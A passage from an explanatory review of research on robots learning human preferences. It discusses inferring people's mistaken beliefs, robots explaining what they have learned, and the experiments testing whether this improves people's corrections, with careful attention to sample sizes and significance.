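| 5% | 40 | −3.4 |

If the gripper really dropped one mug in ten, the arm should take the edge route for the first Jonas and avoid it for the other two. But his comparisons show only the product of how likely he thinks a drop is and how bad he thinks it would be.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* avoids this problem by first observing people on tasks whose goals are known, so that only their beliefs have to be inferred. It then uses those beliefs to infer what they want in other tasks. The method needs several known tasks, because with only one, any action can be explained by a belief that it would lead straight to the goal. In a study with 12 people playing a moon-landing game, the method inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. They landed successfully more often when software adjusted their controls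 to fit this estimate. This suggests that the estimate was useful, though nobody could check it against what the players believed.

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer the belief and the reward together from people's ratings of a robot. In one simulation, the rater thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Methods that assumed the rater's belief was correct learned roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted, while the joint method recovered the right pattern.

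They also had people rate a robot that fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but made a spill more likely. People said a humanoid robot would be more likely to spill than a wheeled one, although the researchers had made it less likely to, and that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. The joint method's estimates agreed with both answers. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct estimated that they cared more about the wheeled robot getting wet. Only 12 people in each group gave valid responses, so the result is encouraging but tentative.

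Gong and Zhang acknowledge that many combinations of reward and belief can fit the same ratings, and that adding an unknown belief increases this ambiguity. Their method uses initial assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are plausible to select one combination. If the assumptions are wrong, more ratings of the same kind may not correct them.

### Crediting what the person thought they saw

People can also misjudge what a robot has just done. In an early experiment described in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, evaluators watched videos of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. The paper proposes treating such approval as approval of the grasp they believed they had seen. It uses the same weighted sum over the person's own features as before, but counts each feature as strongly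 as the person believes it was present. With enough varied videos and a correct account of what the person believed about each one, this gives the person's weights, except for features that never affected their beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The ratings are equally consistent with the evaluator hating security flaws or loving them. Adding one piece of code with a flaw that the evaluator notices resolves the ambiguity, even though they still miss the other flaw.

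For Jonas, the equivalent would be a run in which the mug tilts so far that he can't miss it. The arm would also need a way to tell that he had noticed, so the method still depends on measuring his understanding, even though it might seem to replace that step. The paper suggests using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs when nobody can specify them exactly, but it doesn't test this.

### When the belief never meets the evidence

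An estimate of someone's beliefs can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on people's mistakes assumes that people don't change how they act, but real people learn. If Jonas saw his robot arm follow the edge twenty times without dropping anything, he would probably stop worrying. If the arm still allowed for his old fear, it would misinterpret his next correction.

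But Jonas may never see it. Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious person can keep stopping a robot before it does the thing that would prove them wrong. Each time Jonas pushes the arm away from the edge to protect his coffee, he also misses a chance to find out that his belief is wrong.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people what the robot currently does before asking for their preferences. They add that the recordings must be representative, because showing selected successes or failures would bias people's answers. Jonas could watch ten unselected runs along the edge with a mug of water. Even if he were right about the gripper, all ten runs would be clean about one time in nine, so he could reasonably ask to see a few more.

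## Does telling teachers what the robot has learned improve their corrections?

Sometimes it does. When a robot tells people which feature it is unsure about, they can change what they teach, and in some experiments the robot then learned more. It is less certain that the robot learned more because people understood it better, since few studies have measured both what people believed about a robot and how well they taught it.

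### From a message to a better robot

Suppose the coffee-carrying arm tells its owner that it has not learned about the laptop. If the message works by improving understanding, the owner's mental model (θ_H) becomes more accurate, the owner gives a more informative correction, and that correction moves the learned objective (θ_R) closer to what the owner wants (θ*).

The owner may misread the message, understand it but give a poor demonstration, or give a good demonstration from which the arm learns the wrong thing. In Yuan and colleagues' scouts experiment, full explanations gave people more accurate beliefs than brief ones, but the scouts learned no better. The statements by Mirenzi and Admoni's robot slightly improved people's teaching, but it is unclear whether they made people's beliefs more accurate.

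Even if every step works, the final effect may be small. Say a message improves understanding by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of understanding improves feedback by 0.3, and each standard deviation of feedback improves the learned objective by 0.5. The message then improves the objective by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.075 standard deviations. A researcher would need about 2,800 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Changes in the earlier steps are much easier to detect, which is a practical reason to measure them.

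### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot that asks people to compare two motions also gives them clues about what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues designed a robot that takes this into account when it chooses a question. It picks the question Q that maximises

I(θ*; q) + λ·b(z)

The first term is how much the robot expects to learn about θ* from the person's answer, q. In the second, z is the two-part summary of what the robot has learned (the average features of its planned behaviour and their spread), and b(z) is the robot's estimate of the probability that the person gives to the correct summary after seeing the question. A larger λ puts more weight on revealing what the robot knows.

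To estimate b(z), the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble what it has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖z_Q − z‖²)

Here z_Q is the average and spread of the features in the question. For the robot that can stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them, z might contain an average and spread of 0 for stacking error, and an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3 for height. Suppose one question compares a low motion (0.2) that stacks the dishes with a high motion (0.8) that has a stacking error of 1. The squared distance between z_Q and z is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.61. If both motions stack the dishes, the distance is 0 and the formula gives 1, because the question compares the same two heights without suggesting that the robot is confused about stacking.

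As the robot learns, it gains less information from each new answer, and the second term matters more. Habibian and colleagues prove that the robot eventually asks questions only to reveal what it has learned, provided the person's preferences stay fixed and their answers are consistent.

In simulations, this robot learned as fast as one that only sought information. A robot that only tried to reveal its knowledge learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions. But the simulated people interpreted questions using the robot's formula, so the results can't show how real people would interpret them.

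The ratings by real people are better evidence. In the experiment where a robot could not learn which cup to pick up, the ten participants recognised both this and that it had learned the other two preferences when it used the combined objective. Their average ratings did not show this understanding when the robot only sought information.

The same ten people also taught a robot to stack dishes, and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions when the robot used the combined objective, but answered all twelve when it only sought information. Because the robot always had the chance to learn this task, the experiment can't show whether people would have kept teaching a robot that was still wrong.

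Habibian and colleagues measured people's understanding, but not whether it improved their answers. It could have had little effect on them, because someone comparing two motions only needs to know which they prefer. Knowing the robot's learned objective, θ_R, helps them decide when to stop teaching. In an earlier experiment with ten other people, ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two robots (p = 0.23), but the study was too small to establish that the robots learned equally well.

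### Naming the missing feature

An accurate θ_H is more useful to an owner who chooses what to demonstrate. Merker and colleagues had 12 people teach a real robot arm under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the arm just asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first attempted the task as well as it could, then asked for a demonstration. In the explanation condition, it said which feature it was uncertain how to handle and asked for a demonstration focused on that feature.

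The missing feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each condition. The arm learned from these and a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, and the researchers scored its new behaviour under the true objective.

| Condition | Average change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 |
| Rollout | −0.016 |
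| Explanation | +0.021 |

Participants did significantly better with the explanation than in either of the other conditions (p < 0.001), though the gain was small. Watching the arm's attempt was no better than having no guidance (p = 0.97).

But the arm also processed the demonstrations differently after an explanation. It gave more weight to what they showed about the named feature, on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. In the other conditions it treated all the features alike, since it had no information about what people had concentrated on. Without the extra weighting, the change in the explanation condition was −0.017, about the same as in the others. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.18).

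Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the arm interpreting the demonstrations better. This is an advantage of naming a feature, but not good evidence that the demonstrations were much more informative. With only 12 people, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement.

The explanation did change participants' behavior. When the arm asked about people, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did in the unguided condition. Participants apparently paid less attention to the laptop, as the arm's method assumed they would.

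When the arm asked about the laptop, however, the average score for laptop distance was almost the same as without guidance (0.380 against 0.378), while the standard deviation rose from 0.062 to 0.137. Merker and colleagues found that people had understood the request in two ways. Some brought the arm fairly close to show a safe working distance, and others kept it as far away as they could. Both responses were reasonable because the message named the feature without asking a clear question about it. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

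The explanation did not significantly reduce people's workload (p = 0.48). Five people preferred the explanation, five the rollout and two no guidance. One person who liked the rollout said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to start afresh.

Merker and colleagues measured the demonstrations and the resulting reward, but did not directly test what people believed the arm had learned. They also made sure the explanation always named the right feature. An arm that had to infer which feature to name would sometimes direct its teacher to the wrong one.

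### Studies that measured understanding

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested people's understanding of a music recommender before and after they used it. For five days, 62 people listened to online radio stations that they could adjust by rating songs or asking for more or less of something, such as garage rock. Half of them, chosen at random, received an extra 15 minutes of training on how the system chose songs. Everyone answered six questions about which adjustment would best achieve a given goal, and their scores took account of how many wrong answers they could rule out.

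The extra training gave people a sounder mental model, and the difference lasted all five days. But they were not significantly more satisfied with the songs (p = 0.13), and the soundness of a person's final mental model did not predict satisfaction. The only sign of a benefit beyond this was that people whose mental models improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the system had been worth the effort. Improvement accounted for just 7% of the variation in those answers.

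In the group with extra training, people who made more adjustments and checks also tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.39). They may have learned by making adjustments, rather than adjusting more because they understood more. Kulesza and colleagues argue against this because the correlation in the other group was only 0.01. But the groups had 30 and 32 people, and chance would produce a difference that large between the correlations about 13% of the time.

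The count is also a poor measure of feedback quality, because it included skipping to the next song. The researchers could not compare the system's learned objective with the true one, since only the listeners could judge the songs. The test covered how the recommender worked in general, not what it had learned about a particular listener. The researchers also did not score any corrections, so the study offers only modest support for the idea that people with sounder mental models give better corrections.

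*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), a later study with robots, comes closer to measuring every step. It compared teachers who received explanatory feedback from the robot with teachers who did not. Those who received it predicted the robot's behaviour more accurately and taught more efficiently, and their robot performed better. They did not report significantly better understanding or more certainty about their predictions, so a study that relied on self-ratings would have missed the improvement.

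These results fit the idea that understanding improves teaching, but the feedback could also have improved predictions and teaching separately. For example, an owner who sees the arm move past the laptop can correct that one route without forming a general belief about the arm's weights.

### Letting the teacher correct an explanation

*REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has teachers correct the agent's explanation. The agent reports the reward it assigns to a situation and how much each feature contributed. The teacher approves this explanation or, if it is wrong, chooses the better of two alternatives.

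For example, a self-driving car that has only seen dogs walking with people may learn to stop for a person with a dog but not for a dog on its own. More demonstrations of people with dogs would not correct this, but an explanation showing that the car gives dogs a low weight could reveal the problem before the car meets a stray.

In a simulation of this task, choosing between explanations raised the average reward from −6.1 to −2.6, the best possible. But when the explanations showed only how much each feature mattered, and not whether it raised or lowered the reward, the average was −13.5. The car then couldn't learn from the teacher's choices whether stopping for dogs was good or bad.

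The teachers were simulated. They understood every explanation and always gave accurate feedback, so the results show only what an agent can learn from teachers who make no mistakes. Real owners would probably do worse, since even the practitioners tested by Muslimani and colleagues often misjudged reward functions they could read in full.

### Training people to answer as the robot expects

An owner who knows both θ* and θ_R can still mislead a robot that makes the wrong assumption about how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people answer rather than what the robot assumes.

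Their experiments used a driving game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, and a person compares two short clips. In the first, the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for a total of −2. In the second, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3.

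Someone who adds up the points within each clip prefers the first, but someone who judges the decisions prefers the second, because the vehicle in the first clip ends nine moves from the goal. Its total can now be at most −2 − 9 + 50 = 39 points, when it could have been 44. The first clip therefore has a regret of 5 and the second a regret of 0. A robot that models people as adding up points will treat a preference for the second clip as evidence that coins are bad.

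Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to add up points and another ten to judge decisions by regret, and compared each group with ten who had neither training. They repeated the experiment with new participants, who learned a rule in the driving game and then had to apply it in a spaceship game with different rewards.

| Rule people learned | Game used for the test | Did answers fit the rule better? | Did the robot learn a better reward? |
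|---|---|---|---|
| Add up points | Same | Yes | No |
| Judge by regret | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Add up points | New | Yes | Yes |
| Judge by regret | New | No | Yes |

Training people to judge by regret did not transfer to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired people out, and those who learned this rule reported more trouble focusing and following it. The untrained group's answers also fitted the regret rule fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

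The robot did not always learn a better reward when people followed the rule they were taught more closely. In the original game, people trained to add up points followed that rule more closely, but the robot learned a worse reward from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from point totals alone. In the new game, people trained to judge by regret did not follow that rule more closely, but the robot still learned a better reward from their answers.

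These results need repeating with more people. The researchers compared the learned rewards by inspecting graphs, without a significance test. Their tests of the answers treated each comparison as independent, although each person made 50 comparisons and probably answered many of them similarly. The effects are therefore probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

Changing the question also had some effect. People were more likely to add up points when asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" than when asked which they preferred. But in a version of the game with random outcomes, a question meant to encourage one way of judging paths significantly moved people towards another.

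Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't measure people's beliefs about θ_R. They didn't need to, because they were training people how to answer, not telling them what a robot had learned. Their results show that people can give a robot more useful feedback without understanding its current objective any better.

### Understanding or attention?

A message about the laptop may simply draw the owner's attention to it. In the experiment by Merker and colleagues, the arm told people what it was uncertain about and asked them to focus on that, so the request alone could have changed their demonstrations. The replies in Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting task could have worked the same way, since they mentioned properties that the learner had not ruled out.

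*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests two other possible causes separately: choosing better questions and explaining them. But participants rated how well they understood the purpose of the questions, which doesn't test their beliefs about what the robot has learned.

Better teachers may also already understand the robot better. An attentive owner could be good at both predicting the arm and correcting it, even if neither skill helps the other. Assigning messages at random shows whether a message improves teaching, but not whether understanding is the reason. Mediation analysis can't establish that either if researchers only measure what teachers believe the robot has learned.

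An experiment could separate attention from understanding by using a message for which the two would have opposite effects on what people demonstrate. Suppose the arm has learned to avoid the laptop but not to keep the mug low, and the researcher tells everyone that both matter. Each person then receives a random one of four messages and decides what to demonstrate.

| Message | Prediction if attention matters | Prediction if understanding matters |
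|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| "Please think about the laptop." | More laptop demonstrations | No change |
| "I have learned to avoid the laptop." | More laptop demonstrations | Fewer laptop demonstrations |
| "I have not learned how high to carry the mug." | More height demonstrations | More height demonstrations |

The third message is the most useful because it mentions the laptop but gives people a reason to teach something else. The fourth is like the explanations in existing studies and can't distinguish between the two accounts.

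After the message, the researcher would ask a random half of the participants to predict the arm's route in situations where θ_R and θ* lead to different choices. The other half would go straight to teaching, because the questions might direct participants' attention. The arm should use the same learning rule for everyone, so that a difference in how it learns from demonstrations isn't mistaken for better teaching. After the teaching, the researcher would measure the arm's regret under θ* in new arrangements of the table.

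A second experiment could address the possibility that better teachers also understand more. Everyone would practise predicting a robot arm's routes and see the right answers. Half would practise on the arm they were about to teach, and the rest on an arm with the same features but different weights. Both groups would get equal practice and think about the same features, but only the first would find out what their own arm had learned.

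If the first group taught better, the most likely reason would be that they understood what the arm had learned. If they predicted their arm's behavior more accurately but taught no better, the difficulty would be in turning an accurate belief into a useful correction. The arm might then get better corrections by asking for a particular demonstration, such as carrying the mug low past the laptop, than by describing what it has learned.
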